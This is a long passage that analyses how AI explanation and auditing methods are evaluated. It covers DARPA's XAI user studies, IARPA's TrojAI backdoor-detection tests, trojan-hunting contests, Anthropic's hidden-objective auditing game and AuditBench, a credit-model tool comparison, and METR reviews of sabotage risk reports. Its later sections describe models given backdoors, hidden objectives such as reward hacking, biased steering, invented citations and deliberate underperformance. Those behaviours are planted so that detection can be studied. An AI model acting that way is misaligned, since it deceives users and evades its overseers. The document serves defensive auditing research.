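| PARC | Flying a simulated drone | A map that divides the flight into segments and explains each one |
| Oregon State University | Playing a strategy game | Pictures and text about the reasons for each move |
| University of Texas at Dallas | Recognising activities in cooking videos | A display of the model that users can explore and correct |
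| Rutgers University | Classifying images | A few examples chosen to teach the user how the model decides |

A team whose system explains drone flights would have to train a new model and redesign much of its interface to explain cooking videos. A poor result might then reflect the hurried conversion more than the quality of the system's explanations.

The programme dropped its plan to test the teams' systems against common problems. In the 2016 schedule, these tests were part of the second phase, titled "Comparative Evaluations". By 2019, Gunning and Aha's version of the schedule called this phase "Government Evaluations" and no longer mentioned common problems. In *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program*, Gunning, Vorm and colleagues (2021) write that it soon became clear that exploring many approaches across a range of subjects would be more valuable.

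The programme still held three major evaluations, one in the first phase and two in the second, but the teams now designed and ran the user studies themselves. For the first phase, the Naval Research Laboratory and the psychology team wrote a template setting out what the teams should measure and which conditions they should compare. For the final year, a group at the laboratory under Eric Vorm, a cognitive systems engineer, developed the Explanation Scoring System to grade the design of the teams' studies.

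| | Plan in 2016 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Test problems | Common problems in two areas | Many problems in many subjects |
| User studies | The evaluator supplies participants and analyses the results | The teams design and run their own studies |
| Comparison with existing systems | The evaluator tests them on the common problems | The first-phase template asks each team to include a control condition |
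| What the evaluator judges | The model's accuracy and the explanations' effect on users | In the final year, how well each team designed its study |

Gunning and colleagues say the scoring system covered the task, the subject area, the explanations, the interface that presents them, the users, the hypothesis, the data collection and the analysis. The system turned judgements about these into numbers so the laboratory could assess whether a study's methods were appropriate and robust. Gunning and colleagues do not give the questions, the scale, the weight of each part or any team's score, and there appears to be no published version of the system. Outsiders therefore cannot apply it to other studies or check whether two people using it would reach the same score.

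Grading the design has the advantage that a team can get a good grade for a careful study that finds no benefit. If the laboratory had rewarded only improvements in users' performance, teams would have had a reason to choose easy comparisons. Grading the design also addresses many of the faults that Suh and colleagues found in published human studies, such as testing a tool for specialists on students.

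However, good grades for two studies do not show which explanation method is better. Suppose one team's explanations raise drone operators' correct decisions from 50% to 65%, and another's raise analysts' from 80% to 85%. The first gain is three times as large, but the operators had more room to improve, and the two AI systems may have made different numbers of mistakes. A military buyer would not know which method to use for a third task, even if both studies received full marks for design. The common problems and baselines in the original plan would have allowed a fairer comparison, but only on those problems.

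### What the user studies found

About 12,700 people took part in the programme's user studies. Researchers guided about 1,900 of them through the experiment, in person or by video call, and the other 10,800 did it alone, for example on Mechanical Turk. A local ethics board and then a Defense Department office reviewed each study's plan. These reviews protected the participants but did not check the results.

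Turek, who took over from Gunning as programme manager in 2019, listed the main findings in *Explainable AI (XAI)*, a July 2021 presentation.

- Users prefer AI systems that explain their decisions to ones that do not.
- Explanations improve users' performance only if the task is difficult enough for users to need the help.
- Explanations help more when the AI is wrong, and are especially valuable in unusual cases.
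- The mental effort of interpreting an explanation can make users perform worse.
- Measurements of users can change over time.
- Letting users give the AI advice raises their trust significantly more than explanations alone do.

Turek gives no effect sizes for this list, so readers can't easily judge how strong or consistent the effects were. The first and last findings concern preference and trust, but Buçinca and colleagues' experiments showed that users can prefer and trust the version that leaves them worse at noticing the AI's mistakes. The advice result has some other support, because Turek reports that written rules from users also made a self-driving car safer. Such rules can add knowledge that the model failed to learn from its data.

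The finding about difficulty partly reflects how much room users have to improve. If analysts already make 97% of decisions correctly, explanations can raise their accuracy by at most 3 percentage points. An evaluator should therefore first measure how well users perform without explanations, then choose cases that they often get wrong. Those cases should also occur in real work, or the result will not apply there.

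A similar effect may explain part of the finding about wrong advice. If users without explanations decide correctly in 92% of cases when the AI is right, but in only 30% when it is wrong, explanations can add at most 8 points when the AI is right and 70 when it is wrong. The overall benefit may also be small. If the AI is right 90% of the time, a gain of 10 points on its errors adds only 1 point to the total. The explanations would cancel this gain if they made users just over 1 point worse when the AI is right.

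Other research shows that explanations do not always help when the AI is wrong. In the apartment experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, people who could see the model's formula were often worse at correcting its big mistake. The programme's finding may hold for many of the systems it tested, but without a list of the studies behind it, readers cannot tell which kinds of explanation help people notice errors.

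Turek also describes a study of example-based explanations by Rutgers and GE Healthcare, in which radiologists checked X-rays for a collapsed lung. They could predict the algorithm's answer better than they could identify the condition. This shows they had learned something about how the algorithm behaves, but not that the explanations improved their diagnoses.

One set of results challenges the assumption that explainability reduces accuracy. A team at the University of California, Berkeley used explanation techniques to check whether an image classifier was relying on the same kind of evidence as in its training, and to correct its first answer if it was not. According to Turek, accuracy rose from 82.3% to 85.0% on birds, from 86.9% to 88.3% on dogs and from 87.5% to 88.9% on aircraft. Gunning and colleagues suggest that training a system to explain itself can give it extra guidance about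 what to learn, though they accept that this may not always happen. The Berkeley figures support the narrower claim that developers can use explanation techniques to improve a classifier, but they do not measure whether users understood it better.

### Oregon State's after-action review

A team at Oregon State University designed its own series of experiments, which Dodge, Anderson and colleagues describe in *From "No Clear Winner" to an Effective XAI Process*. The team began by comparing types of explanation. In the first experiment, 124 people watched an AI play a simple strategy game. Some saw heatmaps of what the AI was attending to, some saw bars showing the reward it predicted for each move, some saw both, and some saw neither.

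People who saw both types of explanation described how the AI worked significantly better than people who saw neither. Neither type alone produced a significant improvement. Participants also predicted the AI's next move at 14 points in the game, but their success varied greatly between points, and no version was best at every point. The team then tried an AI that plans by predicting future states of the game. In a study of 22 people, those who could see these plans made 48 statements about the AI's reasoning that drew on the explanations, compared with 20 from those whose AI did not plan ahead.

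The team noticed that participants had to work out for themselves how to use an explanation, so it adapted the after-action review, a debriefing method the US Army developed in the 1970s. A facilitator first explains the situation and the AI's objective. For each decision, people then consider what should have happened, what did happen, why, and what they can learn from it. At the end, they draw conclusions from all the decisions together.

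Khanna, Dodge and colleagues (2022), in *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI*, tested whether this procedure helps people find errors in an AI's reasoning. They recruited 65 people with at least ten hours' experience of strategy games and no training in AI. They assigned participants by coin flip, 33 to a group that used the review and 32 to one that did not. The sessions took place by video call and lasted about two hours, and each participant received a $20 gift card.

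Participants watched an AI lose a game based on StarCraft II, in which two players buy troops and try to destroy each other's bases. The game paused at two decisions. At each one, participants predicted the AI's move, watched what it did and then examined a diagram of its plans. The diagram showed five of the 20 moves the AI had considered, what the AI expected to happen after each, and its estimated chance of winning. Participants had between 10 and 40 minutes per decision to mark anything in the diagram that looked wrong.

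Both groups saw the same diagram, but the review group had to answer more questions, explaining why they thought the AI had made its choice and what they would change. They also had to finish checking one row of the diagram before starting another, and could label each problem they found. The other group only described what the AI had done and could move around the diagram freely.

The diagram contained ten known errors, so the researchers could check participants' reports against a list of correct answers. In one error, the AI predicted that its opponent would have two soldiers of a certain kind, although the opponent had only one building that could produce them and could make only one per round. In another, the AI estimated its chance of winning at above 99% after buying one soldier and 0.1% after buying two of the same kind. The errors came from the AI's learned model, but the researchers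 exaggerated some of them because people in earlier trials had rarely noticed the subtle ones.

| | With the review | Without the review |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported per person | 13.2 | 6.3 |
| Share of the ten errors found (recall) | 23.3% | 8.0% |
| Share of reports that identified one of the errors (precision) | 17.9% | 11.6% |

On average, people in the review group found about 2.3 of the ten errors, compared with 0.8 in the other group. More people in the review group than in the other group found each error. The difference in recall is large and very unlikely to be due to chance. The difference in precision is less certain, with a p-value of 0.046, just under the usual limit of 0.05.

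Khanna and colleagues say that the review made people almost six times as likely to find any particular error, but this figure is an odds ratio. If, for example, 5% of one group and 24% of another find an error, the odds are 5 to 95 and 24 to 76, a ratio of 6, but the second group is only 4.8 times as likely to find it. Averaged over all ten errors, recall was 2.9 times as high with the review.

Each member of the review group also submitted about 11 reports that did not add an error from the list, compared with between 5 and 6 in the other group. Some repeated an earlier report, and others may have described real weaknesses outside the list, but somebody would have to read them all. Whether the extra reports are worth reading depends on how much harm a missed error could do, which is a lot if the AI is going to fly a plane.

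The benefit may come partly from spending more time on the diagram. The review group took significantly longer over both decisions, although the two groups reported similar mental effort among the 51 of 65 participants who completed the questionnaires. Answering questions about causes might make people think more carefully, but so might any task that keeps them looking at the diagram for longer. The review group had the questions, the fixed order and the labels together, so the study cannot separate their effects.

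More importantly, the study does not show whether the explanations helped, since every participant had them. It includes two versions of the full-explanation condition and none of the other three conditions in the laboratory's early template. This was a reasonable choice for the team's question, but no one can use the result to compare Oregon State's explanations with those from Rutgers or PARC.

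The laboratory's score for this study is not public, but the eight headings of the scoring system still help in assessing the study. The assessments in the table are only illustrative.

| Heading | Assessment |
|---|---|
| Task | Finding reasoning errors is close to what a person who tests an AI before use would do |
| Subject area | A game is safe and easy to control, but only a rough substitute for military operations |
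| Explanations | Everyone saw the same ones, which makes the comparison of procedures fair |
| Interface | The researchers cut the diagram down so that it covered all ten errors, while real users would face a much larger one |
| Users | They knew strategy games, but 44 of the 65 were students |
| Hypothesis | The main question concerns one clear difference between the groups |
| Data collection | Random assignment and logs of every click are strengths, but 14 people did not complete the effort questionnaire |
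| Analysis | Two researchers marked a fifth of the reports independently and agreed on 80.6%, but the team had to devise its own formulas for recall and precision |

This would probably earn a good grade as an experiment, but the team was evaluating its own work. It built the AI's explanations and the review procedure, chose the errors and marked the answers. A second team could make the result more convincing by repeating the experiment with a different AI and giving both groups the same amount of time.

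### Who evaluated the programme

Gunning and Aha describe the Naval Research Laboratory as an independent evaluator. It was independent of the eleven teams and had no explanation method of its own in the comparison. But the laboratory and DARPA both belong to the US Defense Department, and the laboratory was part of the programme whose success it would help assess. Dropping the common problems also reduced the laboratory's control over the evaluation, because the teams now chose the tests and collected the data.

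The accounts of the programme as a whole come from the people who ran it. Gunning and Aha wrote the 2019 article while the evaluations were still going on. The 2021 retrospective is by the programme's two managers, Gunning and Turek; Vorm, who led the final evaluation; and Wang, a contractor who gave DARPA technical support. They knew the work better than anyone, but they also had a reason to present it as a success. The journal's reviewers finished within six days of the article's submission, and the journal accepted it after three weeks.

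Gunning and colleagues do report failures. The psychology team was supposed to turn theories of explanation into a computational model to predict how well an explanation would work, and to check its predictions against the teams' results each year. A successful model might have let developers screen explanations before testing them on people. Gunning and colleagues call the computational model "a bridge too far" and say the team produced descriptive models instead, which set out how explanations, understanding, trust and performance affect one another but do not calculate how well a given explanation will work. As with the common problems, the change was visible by 2019, when the schedule referred to a "theoretical" model instead of a computational one.

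Gunning and colleagues also accept that measuring explanations needs much more work, and that developers need measures that are well understood and easy to use. Hoffman (2022) took a bleaker view of the wider field, finding only 28 reports with examples of actual machine-generated explanations in web searches covering the programme's years. Only six gave results for how well people and an AI performed together with different types of explanation. These numbers suggest that the programme's emphasis on testing with people had not yet spread far, though they are not a count of its own studies.

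The programme left a public toolkit of code, papers and reports, so others can reuse many of its methods. They would have to run the shared test themselves to learn which works best.

### AI Forge

DARPA returned to the subject in 2026 with AI Forge, a joint programme with the US National Science Foundation (NSF) and NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). DARPA's June 2026 report, *AI Forge*, sets out research challenges for university teams. One of its three parts concerns interpretability, meaning research that makes the behaviour, decisions and effects of AI systems understandable to people.

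This part puts much more emphasis on faithfulness than the earlier programme did. DARPA warns that automating explanations could produce fluent but unfaithful accounts that lead people to trust a system too much. It wants explanations that make testable causal claims, such as which internal mechanism produced a decision and how that mechanism would behave under stress. Researchers would have to test such a claim by altering the mechanism and seeing whether the decision changed as the explanation predicted, because a user study alone could not settle it.

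DARPA also wants "rigorous, mission-relevant benchmarks" to measure whether interpretability methods are effective. The report does not name any benchmarks, baselines or pass marks, so it is less specific about testing than the 2016 call with its seven steps. But its challenges do include several demands that would affect how evaluators work:

- Systems that generate explanations automatically need continuous verification, because an explanation method that worked on one version of a model may fail on the next.
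- When an AI fails after a long series of actions, tools should find the cause without access to the model's internal parts, and keep records that others can verify.
- When a monitor detects that an AI agent is behaving in an unintended way, interpretability tools should suggest causes that researchers can test.
- For AI systems that do scientific research beyond human expertise, researchers need ways to check whether the evaluators, including automated judges, are themselves reliable.

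The last demand is for meta-evaluation, which the 2016 call did not require. This matters because experts may not recognise a mistake in an AI's scientific reasoning, and an automated judge could make the same mistake. DARPA requires meta-evaluation only for scientific discovery, although the same problem affects the language models that now judge many explanations.

It is unclear who will judge the results, because the interpretability part has no named independent evaluator like the Naval Research Laboratory. DARPA says on its programme page that a forum of companies, universities and government bodies, administered by a nonprofit, will choose, fund and manage the projects. CAISI would be an obvious candidate for evaluator, but DARPA has not given it that role in either document. Eight leading AI companies took part in the January 2026 workshop that helped settle the research challenges.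 Their knowledge of current models is valuable, but they have an interest in which tests the programme adopts, so a separate evaluator would be useful here too.

DARPA received nearly 130 responses to its request for information about AI Forge. On its undated programme page, DARPA still says it will establish the forum and reports no results from funded projects. It intends to revise the research challenges every six months, so the next edition would be due around December 2026.

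## Hidden test sets, blind audits and independent product comparisons

DARPA gave up on a shared test for its explainable AI programme, but such a test can work when the question is narrower. From 2020, IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, ran the TrojAI programme on AI models with hidden backdoors. A backdoor, or trojan, makes a model misbehave when its input contains a particular trigger, such as a certain sticker in a photograph. Research teams built software to detect these models, and NIST tested it on models the teams had never seen.

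Other evaluators run blind audits, in which investigators search a model for a flaw without knowing what it is. Others apply competing products to the same models. The table shows how each approach typically works.

| | Hidden test set | Blind audit | Product comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the problem | The evaluator | The people who planted the flaw | The evaluator |
| Who knows the answer | The evaluator | The people who planted the flaw | Nobody, if the models are realistic |
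| What the tested party gets | Practice cases and a score | The model and any tools the organisers allow | The same models and tasks as its competitors |
| What counts as success | Correct answers on unseen cases | Naming the flaw | Matching the model's behaviour, agreeing with other tools and helping users |
| Main threat to independence | The sponsor wants the programme to succeed | The organiser may have built the model or the tools | Funders or vendors may want a particular result |

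### TrojAI's hidden models

*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes how NIST tested software for detecting backdoors in AI models. The evaluators built 19,264 models, ranging from tiny networks to language models with up to 9 billion parameters, and about half of them had backdoors. In each round, NIST released some labelled models for practice and kept the others on its own computers. Teams submitted their detectors as sealed software packages, which NIST ran without internet access. The programme wanted automatic detectors, and people could have worked out some answers by hand if NIST had released the hidden models.

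A detector gives each model a probability p that it contains a backdoor. NIST's main score was originally cross-entropy, which for one model is

- −ln(p) if the model has a backdoor
- −ln(1 − p) if it does not

Lower scores are better, and a detector that always answers 0.5 scores 0.69. A detector that assigns 99.9% probability to every answer and is right about nine models out of ten also averages 0.69, because each mistake adds 6.91 to the total while each correct answer adds almost nothing. Teams spent a lot of time adjusting their probabilities to avoid such penalties, for example by never answering too close to 0 or 1.

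NIST later switched to ROC-AUC, the chance that a detector gives a random model with a backdoor a higher probability than a random clean one. If five of the ten models had backdoors, the confident detector would score 0.90 and the one that always answers 0.5 would score 0.50. This is a fairer comparison, but it doesn't measure whether the probabilities themselves are accurate. In one early round, a detector had an AUC of 0.71 and a cross-entropy of 6.19, so it must have been confidently wrong many times. Someone checking a single downloaded model needs a probability they can trust, which a good ranking of many models doesn't provide.

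Reese and colleagues describe trigger inversion as arguably the most successful approach. It works backwards from a model to reconstruct a trigger that would make the model misbehave. The table gives AUC scores for this approach from three teams, led by Purdue University, Indiana University and the research institute SRI.

| Models' task | Models in the hidden test | Purdue | Indiana | SRI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
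| Classifying images, February 2021 | 288 | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.93 |
| Judging the sentiment of text, March 2021 | 504 | 0.94 | 0.95 | – |
| Answering questions, September 2021 | 360 | 0.92 | 0.84 | – |
| Finding objects in images, February 2023 | 185 | 0.93 | – | – |
| Detecting malware, February 2024 | 48 | – | – | 0.71 |
| Generating text, April 2024 | 12 | 1.00 | – | 1.00 |

The perfect scores in the last row come from only 12 models, whose backdoors worked more than 95% of the time. The evaluators later tested four teams' best detectors, which had all scored 1.00, on language models with less reliable backdoors. The results varied widely, and the worst detector did about as well as guessing. An attacker might be satisfied with a backdoor that works half the time, so the perfect scores overstate how well the detectors work.

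Teams could still tune their detectors to the hidden test models, because they could submit a new version about every 12 hours and learn a little from each score, so NIST kept a third set of models to check for such tuning. In the image round that the evaluators examined most closely, detectors often did better on the practice models than on the hidden ones, but not significantly better on the test set than on the third set. The secrecy seems to have worked, although detectors from one round often did badly on models from another.

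NIST's answer key listed only the models that the evaluators had given a backdoor, but ordinary training can produce similar weaknesses by accident. For example, a model may learn to associate cows with grass so strongly that a patch of grass changes its answer. If a detector flags such a model, NIST counts a false alarm, even though the detector may have found a real flaw.

### How much explanation tools helped

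TrojAI tested detection rather than explanation, because its main score depended only on whether a detector gave compromised models higher probabilities of containing a trojan. A reconstructed trigger is a kind of explanation, since it is a hypothesis about what makes the model misbehave, but a team could reconstruct the wrong trigger and still get full marks.

The evaluators also tried two interpretability tools on language models, with mixed results. They first trained one sparse autoencoder on a clean model and another on a model with a backdoor triggered by the word "playfully". They expected the second autoencoder to have features that became active only when this word appeared. The active features differed between the two models, but they also differed on harmless text, so the evaluators could not conclude that the autoencoder had found the backdoor.

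The other tool was a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity. For each backdoor in 40 models, the evaluators trained probes to recognise when it was active. The best probe for each backdoor had an average AUC of 0.935 and a median of 0.993. However, the evaluators trained the probes using triggers they already knew, which somebody checking an unfamiliar model would not have. They also picked the best of many probes by its test result, so the average is somewhat higher than a user should expect.

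Removing a backdoor proved harder than detecting one. NIST scored attempts with a formula it called fidelity, which has nothing to do with the fidelity of explanations:

fidelity = (share of the backdoor's success removed) × (share of the model's ability kept)

Results from late 2024 show why the second factor matters. The method that weakened backdoors in language models the most also cut the models' score on a four-option knowledge test to 25%, the same as guessing. The best method had a fidelity of 0.52, not far above the 0.45 of an entry with the same name as NIST's example program. Reese and colleagues conclude that removing backdoors completely is still an unsolved problem.

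NIST's scores are more independent than most in this field, because NIST chose the models, held the answers and ran the software. The final report is less independent, because IARPA's programme manager, the evaluators and the competing teams helped write it. The individual scores are therefore better evidence than the report's general statements about the programme's success.

### Helping people recognise a planted flaw

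Contests can also require entrants to find the trigger itself. *Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models* (2026) describes a European Space Agency contest to identify triggers hidden in models that forecast measurements over time. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest that also tested whether interpretability tools could help other people recognise the trigger.

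The contest used an image classifier and 12 planted flaws from an earlier benchmark, *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023). Some flaws are triggered by a small patch pasted onto a photograph, some by an object naturally present in it, and others by a visual style applied to the whole picture. For each flaw, entrants produced ten images or captions meant to reveal the trigger. A hundred people then tried to pick the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. The best earlier method had achieved 49%.

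An entry by Yun's team set a new record. The runner-up was FEUD, which reconstructs a trigger, captions it and then uses an image generator to make it look more natural. The results Reese and colleagues give for FEUD on each flaw average 45%.

| Type of trigger | Example | Average share of people who chose correctly | Range across four flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | A smiley emoji | 59% | 17–92% |
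| Natural object | A fork | 63% | 3–88% |
| Style | Wood grain | 12.5% | 5–27% |

FEUD's pictures did not help people identify the style triggers. For one of the objects, an apple, people did worse with the pictures than they would have without them, and only 3% chose correctly. The caption described someone holding a blue and green object. An image generator can make a reconstruction more realistic without making it more accurate, and in this case the result probably led people away from the right answer. Another entry, Prototype Generation, deliberately omitted this kind of polishing because it can produce sensible-looking features that the network never learned.

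The entrants knew all 12 triggers, so they could adjust their methods until the pictures matched. The contest's second challenge was a better blind test because it used four more flaws in the same network whose triggers only the organisers knew. Entrants could use any means to guess them. Two of the five entries identified all four triggers (a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant), two identified three, and one identified only the spoon.

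These are good results, but both fully successful methods compared the flawed network with a clean one, which an auditor may not have. The entrants also interpreted their own tools' output, so the challenge measures what a tool can do for an expert who built it. Casper and colleagues describe planted flaws as a basic sanity check, since many real faults will not resemble them.

### Searching a model for a hidden objective

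In 2025, Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, organised an auditing game in which four teams searched a language model for a hidden objective without knowing what it was. The objective was a form of reward hacking, in which a model gets high ratings by exploiting flaws in how it is rated. Three of the four teams found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

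The teams did not know the answer, but not all of them were outsiders. With only four teams and one model, it is also impossible to tell how much of the success came from interpretability tools rather than the teams' skill or luck. The organisers could not repeat the game with the same teams and different tools, because the teams now knew the answer. In a similar game run by the UK AI Security Institute, auditors who could not look inside the models failed to identify the ones that were deliberately underperforming.

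Sheshadri and colleagues made the game repeatable by using a language model as the auditor. They prepared 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. Each version has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and rarely discloses it. The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, questions the model and then submits ten guesses. Another language model decides whether any guess describes the hidden behaviour. The auditor audited each of the 56 models 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools, 11,648 audits in total.

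| Tools in addition to ordinary chat | Share of audits that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| The model continues a piece of text outside a chat, with a second language model writing varied starting texts | 58.0% |
| The model predicts what a user would write, with the same kind of help | 53.2% |
| The auditor supplies the first words of the model's answer, with the same kind of help | 51.6% |
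| Any one of these three without the help | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automatic auditing program | 30.9% |
| Altering the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The three most successful tools help mainly by trying many varied inputs, and none of them uses the model's internal activity. The five tools that use it raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the group of models that was easiest to audit. They made almost no difference on a second group, and they lowered success by 3.5 and 3.8 percentage points on the two groups that most resisted questioning.

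Sparse autoencoders did help the auditor with one model, which is sceptical about AI regulation. The auditor discovered this scepticism in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with an autoencoder, because the active features pointed to regulation and the auditor then asked about it. But two of the tools that don't use the model's internals succeeded in 15 of 16. The researchers had also used this model while developing their tools, so the autoencoder might do worse on a model that wasn't used in development.

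A tool can reveal the right evidence without helping the auditor. For a model that cheats on programming tests, the autoencoder showed features about the format of programming problems, but the auditor asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. In other audits, the model with altered activity reported having faults it did not have, and the auditor wasted time investigating them. These failures resemble those in the apartment experiments, where people made poor use of an accurate explanation. Human auditors might do better than Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, but the study did not test this.

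The scoring is also generous, because an auditor who makes one correct guess and nine wrong ones scores the same as one whose ten guesses all describe the real behaviour. In a real audit, somebody would have to investigate all ten. An auditor could also succeed by luck after listing common faults, such as flattery, so it would be useful to know how often auditors would succeed without questioning the model.

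Most of the researchers were from Anthropic or its fellowship programme, and Anthropic researchers created Petri. The results ease concerns about bias because Petri did worse than chat alone and the interpretability tools did not do especially well. The researchers have released the models and the auditing software, so outsiders can repeat the tests with their own tools.

### Seven companies' tools on the same credit models

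A bank that wants to buy an explanation tool needs evidence about products. FinRegLab, a nonprofit, and its two Stanford partners tested tools from Arthur, H2O.ai, Fiddler, RelationalAI, SolasAI, Stratyfy and Zest AI, along with several free tools. FinRegLab published the first results in April 2022 and updated them in July 2023, so the products have probably changed since then.

The full white paper, *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, describes four models that the researchers trained on real credit records from 2009 to 2017: a logistic regression, a small neural network, a large neural network with hundreds of inputs, and a set of decision trees built with XGBoost. Every company analysed these models, and four companies also supplied their own, trained on the same data. The shared models matter because a company might find its own model easier to explain.

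The companies had to help with three legal duties: telling refused applicants the main reasons for the refusal, checking whether a model disadvantages protected groups, and managing the risk that a model fails when economic conditions change. The researchers judged the companies' tools in three ways.

| Test | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Fidelity | Whether a tool reliably identifies the inputs related to a model's predictions |
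| Consistency | Whether different tools identify the same inputs |
| Usability | Whether the information helps someone do a task, such as improving an applicant's chance of approval |

In VXAI, by contrast, consistency compares repeated runs of one method. Agreement between tools is only indirect evidence of accuracy. If two tools each picked four reasons at random from a form with 20 entries, they would share 0.8 reasons on average. Sharing three would be well above chance, but it could happen because both tools use Shapley values with the same unsuitable reference applicant. Two tools can also disagree without either being wrong, for example if one lists an applicant's card balance and the other lists the share of her credit limit that she has used.

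The researchers found tools that could provide relevant information for each of the three duties, but no tool or approach was best for all three or on every task. They stress that results depend on decisions by the people who set up and monitor a tool, so a bank cannot assume that a product that did well in the study will do well on its own models. The shorter paper, also called *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, reports that automated searches for less discriminatory alternative models could improve measures of fairness, though such searches go beyond explaining an existing model.

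The researchers did not intend to identify the best or worst product, so the study is more useful to banks as a method for comparing products than as a guide to which one to buy. Each company completed the tasks with its own tool, so the results partly reflect the skill of its staff, and a bank's employees might get less out of the same product. The credit bureau that supplied the data required the researchers to hide some descriptions of the inputs, so the companies could not use all their knowledge of lending.

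The evaluators did not sell any of the tools, and none of the seven companies is among the three main funders named in the white paper, which are the Mastercard Center for Inclusive Growth, JPMorgan Chase and Flourish Ventures. This is better than having vendors pay for their own evaluation, but funders can still have a stake in the result. JPMorgan Chase, for example, is a large lender, and lenders would benefit from a finding that complex models can meet the legal requirements. The researchers also consulted lenders, technology companies, civil society groups and academics, which gave people with opposing interests some influence over the study.

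### When the provider gains from the explanation

A good explanation method does not guarantee that the organisation using it will give an honest explanation. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes between situations where people share a goal and situations where their interests conflict. Developers looking for a fault in their own model want the most accurate explanation they can get. A bank explaining why it refused an applicant has a reason to choose an explanation that is hard to contest, because it knows the applicant might use the explanation to challenge the decision.

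The bank can do this without lying, because a different method or reference applicant can give different reasons for the same decision. Bordt and colleagues argue that the bank can therefore pick whichever explanation suits it without anyone outside noticing. They also argue that testing the explanation doesn't solve the problem, because an examiner can at best confirm that it is consistent with the decision. An examiner with enough access to do more would be better off testing the decisions directly, which makes the explanation redundant.

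Suppose a bank's model rejected an applicant but would have approved her if she had either earned $10,000 more or lived in a different neighbourhood. The bank's letter mentions only her income. This is true, but it hides the more troubling reason, since neighbourhood can act as a substitute for race. An examiner's access determines what they can find out.

| Access | What the examiner can check | What remains unsettled |
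|---|---|---|
| The letter | Whether the reason sounds sensible | Whether it is true |
| Permission to run invented applications | Whether more income changes the decision, and whether a different neighbourhood does too | Whether the bank had other explanations and rejected them |
| The model, its data and the explanation software | Also how the reasons change with other methods and reference applicants | Which method and reference are right, unless the law specifies them |

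In this example, the applicant can't discover the problem from the letter alone. The examiner discovers it by changing the neighbourhood and rerunning the model, and the bank's explanation doesn't help. But even an examiner with full access can't declare the letter false.

But direct testing requires the examiner to know what to test. A model with only 20 yes/no inputs can receive more than a million different applications, and the large network in the FinRegLab study has hundreds of inputs. An examiner could run an explanation method on many refused applicants, notice that neighbourhood often ranks highly, and then test its effect directly. The bank's interests would not affect this explanation, because the examiner would choose the method and settings. The examiner would use the explanation only to decide what to test, and would rely on the test of the model for evidence.

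It is unclear how much time this would save. In AuditBench, tools that tried many varied inputs usually helped more than tools that examined the model's internal activity, which suggests that direct testing is often a better use of time. However, credit models are very different from language models, and their inputs are already known.

Rules can also reduce the bank's discretion. If a regulator specified the explanation method and the reference applicant in advance, the bank could no longer choose the most convenient explanation after making its decision, though it would still choose the model. Bordt and colleagues accept that some discretion is unavoidable with complex models, and say that a society unwilling to allow any would have to require simpler models that people can understand directly.

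The argument is about explanations of individual decisions by models that use tables of data, such as loan applications. Within that scope, it gives a strong reason not to accept a provider's chosen explanation as evidence in a dispute, but a less convincing reason for an independent examiner to avoid explanation methods altogether.

### Outside reviews of AI companies' safety reports

AI companies face a similar conflict of interest when they publish reports on the risks of their own models. Outsiders have reviewed some of these reports. In October 2025, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) states that the reviewers saw an unredacted draft and obtained further non-public evidence, in writing and in conversation.

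In March 2026, METR reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6, again with an unredacted copy. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic generally represented its evidence clearly, but more analysis would have improved some parts.

METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) examined Anthropic's case that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating AI research. METR had no objection to how Anthropic presented the evidence, but found that the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating it completely. An outside reviewer can therefore find a weakness in a company's reasoning even when the company has reported its evidence fairly.

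These findings concern the reports' evidence and arguments in general and do not evaluate interpretability methods. It is unclear whether any outside reviewer in 2026 has judged a company's interpretability evidence separately. Companies' reports may not get an outside review at all. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust had the authority to request one for the company's August 2026 report but had not done so.

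To judge such evidence, a reviewer would need to test the company's methods as well as read its unredacted report. Suppose a company reports that its interpretability tools found no sign of a hidden objective. A reviewer with the full records can confirm that the company ran the tools and described the results correctly, but the tools might miss most hidden objectives. To find out, the reviewer could give the company's interpretability team a mix of clean models and models with planted flaws, keep the answers secret, and count how many flaws the team finds. If it found only 4 of 20, a clean result on the company's own model would provide little reassurance.
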